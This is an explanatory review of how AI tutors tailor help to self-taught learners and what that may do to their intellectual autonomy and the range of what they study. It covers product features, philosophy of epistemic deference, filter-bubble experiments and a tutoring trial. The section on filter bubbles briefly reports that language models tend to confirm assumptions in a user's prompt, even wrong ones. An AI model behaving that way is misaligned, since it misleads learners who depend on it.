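# AI tutoring and self-directed learners: effects on intellectual autonomy and on the range of what is learned

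## What is being asked, and how AI tutors tailor their help

An AI tutor is a program that explains a subject in conversation and adjusts the explanation to the person asking. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text how to continue any text it receives, and so can answer questions on almost any topic. The best-known general assistants are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic), and all three now have study features. Schools and universities use them, and so do self-directed learners, who mainly teach themselves and have no teacher or syllabus to offset the assistant's influence. Tailored help might take these learners further into an idea than they could go alone, but it might also leave them reliant on the software and familiar with less of the subject.

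An AI tutor can answer the same question accurately in several ways, each of which would teach the learner different things. Suppose a bookkeeper teaching herself economics asks, "What causes inflation?" Economists give several answers, and the reply may lead with the money supply, government spending, or shortages of oil and grain. It may rely on graphs or avoid them. It may link to a central bank but not to any critics of central banks. It may end with an offer to explain how interest rates work, and if she accepts, she will spend the next half-hour on that instead of on Germany's hyperinflation in 1923. If the software has stored her earlier chats about refinancing her house, it may base the whole explanation on mortgages.

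### Self-direction, self-regulation and autonomy

The article *Self-directed learning*, on the education site infed, attributes the prevailing definition of the term to the educator Malcolm Knowles. In 1975 he described people who "take the initiative, with or without the help of others" in working out what they need to learn, setting goals, finding people and materials to learn from, choosing methods and judging the results. Learners who use a tutor can therefore still be self-directed, as long as they choose the aims, the materials and the pace.

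Studying alone does not meet that standard. According to EBSCO's *Self-directed learning*, some educators use the same term for instruction in which the instructor sets the content and students master it at their own pace. Someone revising alone for an entrance exam controls little besides the pace. Most experiments on AI tutors have recruited students in roughly that position. Experiments on students whose exam fixes the topics cannot show whether an assistant changes which topics people choose.

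Intellectual autonomy is the ability and disposition to direct one's own inquiry and to judge for oneself what to believe and whom to trust. Philosophers dispute how much reliance on others it permits. Studies more often measure one part of it, self-regulation, which means planning, monitoring and correcting one's own study. *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (Kucharski, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes the psychologist Barry Zimmerman's version, a cycle in which learners set goals and plan, manage their attention and track their progress, then evaluate the result and adjust. The bookkeeper could do all of this perfectly and still believe whatever the assistant told her about inflation. Philip Candy, a writer on adult education cited in the infed article *Self-direction in learning*, described the choice for teachers as one between "self-managing learners"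 and "self-determining people".

Having options is an even weaker condition. An assistant that offers three follow-up questions gives the bookkeeper a choice, but she exercises autonomy in choosing only if she can judge whether the questions are worth asking and can think of another herself.

### How a language model tailors its reply

Tailoring, or personalisation, means any adjustment of content, difficulty, explanation or suggestions to one learner. The underlying model is usually the same for everybody, and the software does most of the tailoring by changing the text it passes to the model along with the question.

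Much of how an AI tutor tailors its help depends on the learner's wording. A model answers "What causes inflation?" differently from "Does the Phillips curve survive anchored expectations?" because the two kinds of question get different kinds of reply in the text it learned from. In *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, OpenAI encourages learners to use this by stating their level, their exact topic and what they already understand in the first message.

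Developers add their own instructions, which the model receives with every message. ChatGPT's study mode ran on such instructions when it launched. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says the company wrote them with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy, and accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" because instructions are quick to revise. The company planned to train the behaviour into its models later. Google had started training its models to teach earlier. Its *Guided Learning in Gemini* says the team found that better prompting was not enough, so it developed LearnLM to build teaching methods into the models. Instructions can also specify when to teach. A sample for a calculus course in Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) tells Claude to tutor when a student asks about a concept or a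 problem, to help directly when she asks for a summary or study materials, and to check with her when the request is unclear.

Memory software keeps notes about the person or past conversations, selects what seems relevant to a new question and gives it to the model with the question. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to write its web search queries. OpenAI gives the example of a restaurant search that takes account of diet. If the bookkeeper's query about inflation went out with "homeowner" in it, the search would return different pages, and she would have no way to notice which ones had dropped out.

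In retrieval, a search program looks through the web or files the learner has uploaded and passes matching passages to the model to use in its reply. *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) describes notebooks inside Google Search where learners can collect slides, articles and earlier AI conversations and ask questions about them. Answers that draw on a notebook depend on what the learner put in it, so someone who collects writing from only one school of economics will mostly get that school's views.

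The most structured method is an explicit learner model, an item-by-item record of what one person can and cannot yet do. *5 ways to learn with study notebooks in the Gemini app* (Walport, 2026) introduced an example, Google's study notebooks, in June 2026. The learner uploads a syllabus or readings and takes a diagnostic quiz. Gemini breaks her goal into more than 100 objectives, labels groups of them "Strengths", "Focus areas" or "Not started", updates the labels after each quiz and ranks the lessons she should take next, much as older tutoring programs select exercises by algorithm. She can ignore the ranking and browse. But of the tasks on Knowles's list, the software now diagnoses her needs, proposes the next step and evaluates the result, while she still chooses the goal and the materials. The design suits learning from a syllabus, but it is less clear how it would serve someone who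 does not yet know what her question is.

### Who starts the help, and how much it gives away

Help is on-demand when the learner asks for it and system-chosen when the software determines its timing or content. Kucharski and colleagues divide adaptive software more finely, by whether the program imposes an adjustment, suggests it or lets the learner pick from a restricted set. A single exchange often mixes on-demand and system-chosen help. For example, the bookkeeper asked about inflation, but the software chose to offer her interest rates as a topic.

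A learner who seeks help can ask for a hint, which leaves the next step to her, or for the answer, which does that step for her. Suppose she wants to know the total rise in prices over three years with inflation of 5, 3 and 4 per cent. If she asks what to do with the three rates, the tutor can point out that each rise applies to prices that have already gone up. She still has to multiply 1.05 by 1.03 by 1.04 to get about 12.5 per cent. If she asks for the total, the tutor gives her that figure and she gets no practice. Both requests are on-demand, so a study that counts only how often people sought help will treat them as the same behaviour.

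### What the main products offer in late 2026

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each have a mode that leans towards hints. ChatGPT's study mode is available on every plan. Its replies may begin with questions about what the learner already knows or where she got stuck, followed by an explanation built in layers and a test of her understanding. Gemini users can switch on Guided Learning below the text box, according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*. Claude has a "Learning" style, which Anthropic first limited to customers of its education service and opened to all users in 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Claude's default style is "Normal", according to a University of Pittsburgh guide.

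So a self-taught adult has to choose the slower kind of help and can drop it at any moment; OpenAI lists easy switching among study mode's key features. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may sometimes give a direct answer even with the mode on, and advises users to ask for hints instead. Parents can schedule study mode for teenagers and some universities can require it, but nobody does this for the bookkeeper. Google's newest extension of Guided Learning is also for schools. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced on 3 November that Guided Learning was coming to Google Classroom and to Search. The Search version starts as a pilot for student accounts in selected American schools, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). Everyone else can already ask Search for practice quizzes.

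Defaults for memory vary. Claude's is on from the start for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can read, edit and delete each remembered topic, and Claude's memory leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless they opt in. ChatGPT may show a list of the personal sources behind a reply, though OpenAI cautions that the list may omit some factors. ChatGPT users can get an unpersonalised reply by opening a temporary chat without memory, but study mode does not run in temporary chats, so they have to turn memory off altogether to study without their history. In Gemini, the option to draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search is off until the user connects them. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to infer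 that a father loves golf when he is there only for his son. A series of questions about mortgages is equally weak evidence of why somebody wants to understand inflation.

Unprompted suggestions have had a less steady history. OpenAI launched Pulse, a daily set of research summaries that ChatGPT prepared overnight. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argued that asking questions is "limited by what you know to ask for", a limit that applies directly to self-directed learners. Pulse chose its topics using memory, thumbs up or down, direct requests, connected apps and the news, and included material adjacent to what the user had already explored. OpenAI has since announced Pulse's retirement, and its *ChatGPT Pulse* page directs users to scheduled tasks instead. Users now have to set up the daily briefing themselves, though the software still supplies its contents. Google has moved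 the other way with Gemini's Daily Brief, which draws on email, calendar and past chats every morning and suggests next steps towards the user's long-term goals, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*.

### Four outcomes, and two ways to measure range

Debates about these products tend to conflate four outcomes. Depth is how far a learner gets into a subject, meaning whether she can explain why something is so, apply it to a new case and pursue the question it raises. Dependence is reliance on the assistant that leaves her less able or less willing to work without it. Narrowing is a fall in the range of topics, sources or viewpoints that one learner meets. It is usually called a filter bubble when it comes from a system that selects content to fit her past behaviour or stated views. Convergence means that different learners become more alike in what they know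 or do, which can happen even if nobody's own range shrinks.

The range of what a learner studies can be measured from the share of study time each subject gets. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares, and it rises towards 1 as one subject takes over. Entropy, measured in bits, is the sum of each share multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, and it falls towards 0 as one subject takes over. If the bookkeeper divides her time equally among economics, history, statistics and Spanish, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the entropy is 2 bits. If economics takes 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the entropy is about 1.36 bits. One divided by the index gives an "effective" number of subjects, which drops from 4 to about 1.9. Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest share, so the index mainly reflects the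 dominance of economics, while entropy responds more to the subjects with small shares.

Neither number reflects how different the subjects are, so four branches of statistics would score the same as her original four. A worse score does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong, since 70 per cent on economics may be what she intended and what depth requires. The measures also miss convergence between learners unless someone pools their data. Ten people who each split their time equally over the same four subjects score 2 bits each, and they would score the same if each had four subjects that nobody else in the group studied. The pooled score is still 2 bits in the first case but about 5.3 in the second.

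### Which studies bear on which outcome

Randomised trials, which assign learners to a tutor by chance, can show whether tailored help raises test scores. Those scores are evidence of depth to the extent that the test requires understanding. Researchers usually report the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), dividing it by the spread of scores so that results from different tests can be compared. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a 2-point advantage is 0.2 SD. A trial provides evidence about dependence only if it measures how learners perform without the assistant. Experiments that remove the assistant partway do this directly, and some also record whether people give up sooner. Researchers can test whether on-demand access contributes to dependence by varying who decides when help comes.

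To study narrowing, researchers need learners who are free to choose what they look at. Search experiments give participants that freedom for an hour or so, and researchers can count the sources and viewpoints they encounter. Comparing what different participants write gives some evidence on convergence. Researchers can also test the AI systems by posing the same question under different user profiles and comparing the replies. These tests show what a learner would see but not what she would do with it, because no learner takes part. Records of real behaviour cover many people over months, which makes them suitable for studying both narrowing and convergence. But people who take up an assistant differ from those who do not, and the records alone seldom separate the effect of the tool from the habits of its users. Interviews and surveys are poor evidence of skill, because people misjudge how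 much they have learned, but they are the most direct way to find out what a self-taught learner was aiming at. Without knowing her aim, a researcher cannot tell whether she went from four subjects to one because of the software or by her own decision.

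## Arguments about autonomy, dependence and narrowing

Whether the bookkeeper loses autonomy by relying on a tutor depends on what autonomy requires. The most demanding standard is complete self-reliance, under which every question to a tutor is a small failure of autonomy. *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who described this supposed ideal as a person who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties.

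### Trusting a source one cannot check

Fricker herself thinks that limited beings should not hold themselves to this standard. A person has little time and few skills, so she can find out for herself only a small part of what she wants to know. Other people know much of the rest, and she can often tell that they are better placed to know it. If she refuses their word anyway, she gives up knowledge and gains only independence. A being that could find out everything for itself would lose nothing by refusing testimony, but humans would. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote in 1985 that if he refused to rely on others he would end up with "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs".

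The bookkeeper cannot survey thousands of shop prices to check the inflation rate. She took the figure from a statistics office long before she had an AI tutor, so relying on others is not a new loss. But Fricker's argument also requires that she can tell who is better placed to know, which a beginner may be unable to do. A statistics office has a reputation, published methods and rivals who would object to a bad figure. A tutor answers questions about inflation, tax law and medieval trade in the same assured prose, whether or not it is equally reliable on all three. Researchers could test whether learners can tell reliable replies from unreliable ones by planting errors in some of a tutor's replies. Learners who reject the false replies much more often than the true ones are trusting selectively, as Fricker's argument requires.

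Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a stronger kind of deference. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A conscientious person wants beliefs that are true and that will survive her own later reflection.
2. On some subjects she can judge, conscientiously, that she will do better by believing what an authority believes than by working it out herself.
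3. On those subjects the authority's view should replace her other reasons, because weighing it against them would worsen her record.
4. So deferring is something a self-governing person does for reasons of her own, and it is compatible with autonomy.

Zagzebski calls this replacement of reasons "pre-emption" and adapts it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. To see its appeal, suppose the tutor gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions about economics right, the bookkeeper alone would get 70 right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 32 questions, and the tutor will be right on 28 or 29 of those. Unless she has a special reason to trust herself on a particular question, she will usually be wrong when she overrules the tutor. It does not matter that the tutor is a machine. Zagzebski accepts that a GPS system can be authoritative for her, although she thinks trust between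 people gives human authority something more.

The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that a person can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replied that an expert can likewise report that the evidence is inconclusive, and one should then follow her in suspending judgement. This reply works only if the authority reports when the evidence is inconclusive. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how people direct their own learning, describes a persistent mismatch between the confidence of language models and their accuracy. If an AI tutor seldom indicates that the evidence is inconclusive, the learner has to decide for herself when to doubt its answers.

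In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers pre-emption as a way of deferring to AI and rejects it. He argues that when a system has a strong record, users are tempted to assume it has already considered whatever they know. If the system also shapes what they see, its failures are hard to notice. If it gives a verdict without reasons, a person who has set her own reasons aside is left with none. This last point is weaker against a tutor that explains its answers at length, though a fluent explanation need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

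Lange proposes that users treat the AI's output as one weighty reason alongside their own. They should still defer by default, except where the question lies outside the system's validated domain, where the system shows bias or recurring errors, where a comparably reliable source disagrees, or where they hold evidence it probably did not consider. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the tutor makes a learner right more often only if the tutor is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules, and Lange's exceptions are best read as an attempt to identify those cases. A doctor reading a scan can often apply them, because she has training and a patient in front of her. The bookkeeper can hardly judge whether a question about inflation expectations falls outside what the tutor does well, but she can look for a second source, which takes habit more than expertise. In practice, a beginner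 may be able to apply little of Lange's proposal beyond checking a second source.

All this concerns true belief, but a learner usually wants to understand as well. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects that replacing all of one's earlier reasons with an authority's word has problematic results. Suppose the bookkeeper has worked out why higher interest rates tend to slow price rises, and then discards her reasoning because the tutor agrees with her. She still holds the same belief, but she can no longer say when it might fail. Zagzebski herself holds that moral understanding cannot come from testimony, though other people can help one towards it, and much the same seems true of economics. Pre-emption may therefore be a bad policy for learning a subject, even if it is a good one for looking up a fact.

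### Beliefs and skills of one's own

The philosopher J. Adam Carter asks when a belief is enough of one's own to count as knowledge. Tweedt, reviewing Carter's 2022 book *Autonomous knowledge*, retells his case of Ann and Beth, who both believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Ann read it in a book, while Beth was brainwashed by scientists into believing it. Carter argues that knowledge must be the knower's own doing and that compulsion rules this out, so Ann knows and Beth does not. On his definition, a belief is not autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive abilities and, as a result, cannot easily give it up.

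A learner reading a tutor's explanation is like Ann in that she has to understand the words and could drop the belief on hearing a good objection. So by Carter's test, ordinary tutoring seldom prevents knowledge, even when she reads lazily. But being able to drop a belief does her little good if she never hears objections. For example, the tutor's stored notes might lead it to leave out critics of central banks month after month. Carter's condition concerns how a belief arose, so it can miss how a tutor steers what someone looks into next.

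Carter extends the argument to skills. He argues that a chip that makes someone play a good chess move without knowing why does not give that person know-how. He allows that this can change over time if the user learns where the device misfires and how to correct for it. Tweedt objects that autonomy then looks like nothing more than skill. That may be a problem for Carter's theory, but it makes the idea easier to test, because researchers can measure skill. They could give learners a new problem with the tutor switched off. They could also present evidence against something the tutor had taught, and test whether these learners revise their belief as readily as people who learnt the same thing from a textbook.

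Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Its typical features are working things out oneself, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. In their example, a nine-year-old named Agnes has minimal autonomy when she writes with the grammar checker Grammarly. If Agnes is instead a professional editor, her autonomy remains high because she can judge each correction.

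This is awkward for self-directed learners, who are often beginners in the subjects they ask about. If Bracker and van Woudenberg are right, the same assistant should harm unaided performance more in people who knew little at the start. They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which someone becomes dependent while believing herself competent. Such a learner should predict a higher score for herself without the assistant than she actually gets.

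### Effort, help and giving up

People who worry about dependence usually reason that thinking skills develop through use, that an AI tutor lets learners use them less, and that people tend to take the easier route. On this view, learners' skills weaken, which makes the next request for an answer more tempting. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) warns on these grounds of reduced critical thinking and a loss of agency. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) adds that ready-made answers can nudge students towards conventional reasoning, and it quotes a student who "just didn't feel the need to actually engage my brain". Her remark shows that the temptation exists, but not how much she would have learnt by resisting it.

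The best psychological support for the worry comes from research on "desirable difficulties", a term the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced in the 1990s for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but improve what people remember and can apply later. Examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing types of problem, and recalling an explanation from memory instead of rereading it. Performance during practice is therefore a poor guide to learning, and a tutor that makes every exercise go smoothly could seem effective while people are using it even if they learn little.

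A difficulty is desirable, however, only if the learner can overcome it. The bookkeeper who meets an unexplained logarithm and has nobody to ask may give up. Nearly free help that is still available when she asks the same question a fifth way might keep her going. Desvaux and colleagues cite evidence that people are least curious when they have no clue about an answer or feel sure they already know it. A hint that gives her some idea of the answer could therefore restore her interest. They also describe a feedback loop in which learners find it rewarding to notice their own progress and then explore more.

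Suppose that on her own the bookkeeper would retain 80 per cent of each chapter she read in a ten-chapter textbook but give up after three, retaining 2.4 chapters' worth in total. With the tutor she retains only 50 per cent of each chapter but finishes eight, so she ends up with more overall, 4 chapters' worth. But if she would have finished eight chapters anyway, she would have retained 6.4 without the tutor, which is 2.4 chapters' worth more than with it. The case for help therefore depends heavily on how likely she was to quit. It also depends on whether remembering half of one chapter is enough for her to understand the next.

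Students with deadlines and a teacher probably quit less often than adults studying at night, so classroom results could understate this benefit for the self-taught. A fair comparison would test everyone who started, including those who quit, and would do so some weeks later without the assistant.

The kind of effort the tutor removes also matters. Desvaux and colleagues distinguish effort that builds understanding from effort spent on things like deciphering a confusing presentation. They cite a 2024 study in which students using a language model reported less mental load but analysed the material less well, which suggests that the model had removed some of the useful effort. They concede that there is little research on how language models affect curiosity, and that they extrapolate much of their case from work on search engines and cognitive load. A tutor could plausibly remove useful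 effort or help learners persist, but there is little direct evidence so far of either effect in self-taught adults.

### Not knowing what to ask

On-demand help is limited because a beginner cannot ask about an idea she has never heard of, and she may not realise that anything is missing. The bookkeeper could question her tutor about inflation for weeks without learning that economists disagree about how to measure it. OpenAI used this limit to argue for Pulse, and it is a reason to let software make suggestions.

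Experiments with children give it some support. Desvaux and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which a digital agent gave primary-school pupils cues to things they probably did not know. After a text about living conditions on Mars, for instance, the cue might be "using powerful spaceships", and the pupil had to make up a question about it. The pupils later asked better questions of this kind on their own. A 2022 study with a similar design found the same pattern, and the children also learnt more when exploring by themselves. Another training program improved children's sense of what they did and did not know, but the improvement had disappeared by a later test.

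In the 2020 study, the agent gave the child a cue, and the child still had to form the question. An assistant that offers finished questions to click on removes the step the children were practising. To find out whether suggestions build independence, researchers would have to turn them off after some weeks and count the worthwhile questions learners think of unprompted and the topics those questions cover.

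Suggestions about what to study next also steer learners, because those who most need them are the least able to judge whether they are good. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises this concern about "nudges", prompts that influence a choice without removing the alternatives. It argues that people find the truth partly through many separate, adaptive efforts at learning, and that AI systems can nudge very large numbers of people in ways they do not notice. Even well-meant nudges could therefore weaken this shared process and undermine autonomy, a possible result that the paper calls "soft totalitarianism".

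That phrase is too strong for a list of follow-up questions, which a learner can ignore. Textbooks have steered beginners for centuries, and a standard one gives every reader the same chapters in the same order. Tailored suggestions might even lead learners to more varied topics. But the argument is right that the comparison should be between groups. If people who use the same assistant come to study more similar things than people who use textbooks, libraries or ordinary search, that is evidence of convergence, even if each of them feels free.

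### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Eli Pariser, an American writer and internet activist, made the best-known argument about narrowing in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Websites select what to show people by predicting what they will click on. People choose from what they are shown, and their choices shape the next prediction. Because the selection is invisible, people do not notice what they are no longer shown. Pariser concluded that each person may end up seeing a shrinking range of information that is different from everyone else's.

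An AI tutor with memory could work in this way, but it can also narrow an answer without a long record of the learner. Desvaux and colleagues note that language models tend to confirm assumptions in the user's prompt, even wrong ones. If the bookkeeper asks why government spending caused the latest inflation, her question already leaves out the money supply and oil as possible causes. One leading question can have much the same effect as a filter bubble. To separate the effects of memory and wording, researchers would have to vary the stored profile and the wording of the question independently.

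In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that discussions of social media often confuse. An epistemic bubble is missing relevant voices, perhaps by accident, while members of an echo chamber have learnt to distrust outside voices. Nguyen argues that mere exposure to evidence can break a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber, because its members distrust the source.

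A tutor that never mentions critics of central banks leaves the bookkeeper in a bubble, which one good article could correct. If the tutor had told her that such critics are all cranks, she would be in an echo chamber, and the same article might confirm her low opinion of them. A tutor whose developers want it to seem balanced is more likely to omit a view than to disparage it, so bubbles are probably the more common risk. Researchers could test this by giving learners a strong statement of the missing view. Learners in a bubble should take it into account, while those in an echo chamber should trust it less than comparable learners who never used the tutor.

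### An illustration with two topics

The feedback loop in Pariser's argument can produce lopsided results even when a learner has no preference. In a hypothetical example, an assistant offers the bookkeeper either economics or history at each session, and she accepts whatever it offers. It chooses at random, with each subject's probability proportional to the number of sessions she has spent on it, counting one imaginary session of each at the start. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a version in which one draws a coloured ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour.

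The first offer is equally likely to be either subject. If it is economics, the count becomes 2 to 1, and the next offer is economics with probability 2/3. After two sessions, the counts 3 to 1, 2 to 2 and 1 to 3 each have probability 1/3. Likewise, after any number of sessions, every possible count is equally likely. In each run, the share of economics settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of these learners therefore end up spending more than 75 per cent of their time on one subject, through early luck alone.

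Now suppose the assistant chooses a fixed fraction e of its offers by tossing a fair coin. The counts total n, and economics is ahead with a share of 1/2 + g, where g is the gap. The next offer is economics with probability 1/2 + (1 − e)g, so the expected gap after that session is g × (1 − e/(n + 1)). If e = 0, the expected gap stays at g. If e is above 0, these factors multiply over many sessions, and the expected gap shrinks roughly in proportion to n to the power of −e.

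The expected gap shrinks slowly when e is small. Halving it takes 2 to the power of 1/e times as many sessions, which is 1,024 times as many if one offer in ten is random (e = 0.1) and 16 times as many if one in four is (e = 0.25). In the first case, a lead that arose in the first ten sessions would still be half as large, on average, after about ten thousand. Chance also keeps adding small new gaps, which fade like n to the power of −1/2. When e is above 1/2, these new gaps dominate, so the typical gap shrinks only at that rate.

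The bookkeeper may want to spend most of her time on economics, so an even split is not the goal. An even split also leaves out statistics, Spanish and every other subject that was never in the urn. The lopsided outcomes are a problem because they result from an accident and not from her reasons. A real learner can refuse suggestions, and if she refuses often enough, the split will come to follow her interests. Researchers could test how far real learners do this by choosing their first few suggestions at random and checking, months later, whether those suggestions still predict what they study. If they do not, early accidents are much less of a concern.

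### Experiments on recommendations

The evidence on filter bubbles comes mostly from political content, and much of it is less alarming than Pariser's argument. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025) notes that studies have challenged the idea that recommendation algorithms mostly surround users with uniform opinions, but it describes the algorithms' causal effect on polarisation as unsettled.

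Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 American participants. For three of the experiments, they built an imitation of YouTube with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage. Participants saw a first video and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. For some participants, two recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two opposed it, while for others three agreed and one opposed it. Sessions averaged 23 minutes.

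The slanted mix changed what people watched. It raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. Random clicking would have shifted the share by about 12 points. Opinions, trust in the media and hostility towards the other party hardly changed. The exceptions were two shifts in opinion, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, in the same minimum-wage experiment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers fixed the order of the videos so that some participants saw increasingly extreme ones, and again found no substantial polarisation.

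This is good evidence against the claim that a slanted list of suggestions quickly changes minds. It is much weaker evidence against narrowing, because the recommendations did affect the range of what people watched, and for a learner that range is itself an outcome. In Nguyen's terms, the slanted list produced something like a mild bubble, with little sign of the distrust that marks an echo chamber. Liu and colleagues also note that 23 minutes is too short to rule out effects over months or years.

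Most Americans have heard a lot about gun control, whereas a beginner may have no view on what causes inflation. The results for participants with moderate views bear on this difference. The researchers also randomly assigned the slant of the first video these participants saw, and it did affect their opinions. The estimated effects were two or three times the smallest recommendation effect that the experiments could reliably detect. For a person without firm views, the starting point may matter more than what the software recommends afterwards.

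A longer experiment found that such effects can persist after the algorithm is switched off. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of the social network X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 SD. It had no significant effect on party allegiance or on hostility between parties. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable opposite effect. The researchers' explanation is that these people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to.

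Following an account on X is very different from studying economics, but a self-taught learner also builds up sources, notes and interests that outlast the suggestions that led to them. If so, researchers who turn off suggestions for people who have used an assistant for a year could find no change and wrongly conclude that the suggestions never mattered. They would learn more by recruiting people just starting a subject, giving a randomly chosen half of them suggestions, and comparing the range of what the two groups study for several months after the suggestions stop.

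## Randomised trials of tailored tutoring

Most trials of AI tutors compare students who have one with students who do not. A gain could come from tailoring, or from extra practice, quicker feedback or an explanation that would have suited anyone. To measure what tailoring adds, researchers have to give both groups the same tutor and tailor only one group's lessons, but few do this. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) notes that much of the work on tutoring with language models assumes that a model will personalise its teaching once it has information about the learner, without measuring whether that information changes the teaching.

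### Adaptive exercises in a Python course

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, isolated one kind of tailoring, the order of exercises. They ran a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025. Every student watched the same recorded lectures and could question the same GPT-4o chatbot, which had instructions to withhold answers until the student had made an effort. In each of the ten modules, students usually had to solve 15 of 40 practice problems. A randomly chosen half of the students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while for the other half a program chose the difficulty of each problem based on the student's work so far. Both groups had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in every module.

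The course ended with a two-hour handwritten exam without devices. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with adaptive exercises scored about 0.15 SD higher, or roughly 35.5 marks out of 100 compared with 32. Both groups had the chatbot during the course but not in the exam, so the difference measures the effect of adaptive ordering on unaided performance.

Chung and colleagues also randomised the chatbot's teaching style. One version asked students to explain their reasoning, another relied on structured repetition, and a third acted as a study partner. Exam scores did not differ meaningfully between the three versions. All three withheld direct answers, so this comparison cannot show what happens when a chatbot gives them.

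### How software estimates what a student knows

A program that picks exercises must estimate the student's knowledge, which nobody can observe directly. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a long-established method, treats a skill as either mastered or not and keeps a running probability of mastery. Suppose the bookkeeper is practising compound price rises, and the program puts the probability that she has mastered them at 0.4. In its model, people who have mastered the skill still answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and people who have not guess correctly 20 per cent of the time.

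She answers correctly. The probability that she has the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that she lacks it and guesses correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The new estimate of mastery is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. She may also have learnt something from the exercise. If one in ten people who lack the skill acquire it at each attempt, the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.4 to about 0.08, or to 0.17 after the same allowance for learning.

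This method would have failed in Taipei. Students there resubmitted their code until it worked, so everyone ended with a correct answer, and hardly anyone was right first time because small errors of syntax were so common. Chung and colleagues instead counted serious attempts, and replaced the yes-or-no state of mastery with a continuous one. For each student and module, their program works as follows:

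1. **Hidden knowledge state.** Three unknown numbers describe the student: how many serious attempts a standard problem takes at first, how many it will take after full practice, and how quickly the first number falls towards the second.
2. **Starting estimate.** The program takes many candidate sets of these three numbers from earlier students' records and gives each a probability. A statistical model predicts whether this student will learn quickly or slowly, using time taken, code edits and a language model's rating of earlier chats with the tutor.
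3. **Evidence.** After each problem, a language model reads the successive versions of the student's code and counts the changes in logic, ignoring typos and formatting.
4. **Updated estimate.** The program raises the probability of the candidates that made this count likely and lowers the rest.
5. **Simulated plans.** For each of four difficulty levels, it simulates 50 possible runs of the next ten problems and scores how well the difficulty matches the student's simulated skill.
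6. **Next difficulty level.** It sets a problem at the level with the best average score, then repeats the process from step 3.

The fourth step uses the same rule as the bookkeeper's example. In a hypothetical case, a student needs four serious attempts at first and will eventually need one, and the program has only two possible learning speeds, 0.5 (fast) and 0.1 (slow), which are equally likely. Each problem multiplies the remaining gap of three attempts by e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty)), where difficulty runs from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. After an easy problem, the gap is about 1.65 for a fast learner and 2.66 for a slow one. Adding back the one attempt and then reducing each total by a tenth to allow for slips gives expected counts of 2.4 and 3.3.

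Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, the probability of needing only one attempt is 0.220 for a fast learner and 0.122 for a slow one. If she needs only one attempt, the probability that she is fast therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.220 / (0.220 + 0.122), or about 0.64.

The researchers set the rules for matching difficulty to skill by hand. The preferred difficulty rises to medium when the student has closed 40 per cent of her gap, to hard at 60 per cent and to very hard at 80 per cent. She has no say in this, so the exercises are help chosen entirely by the system.

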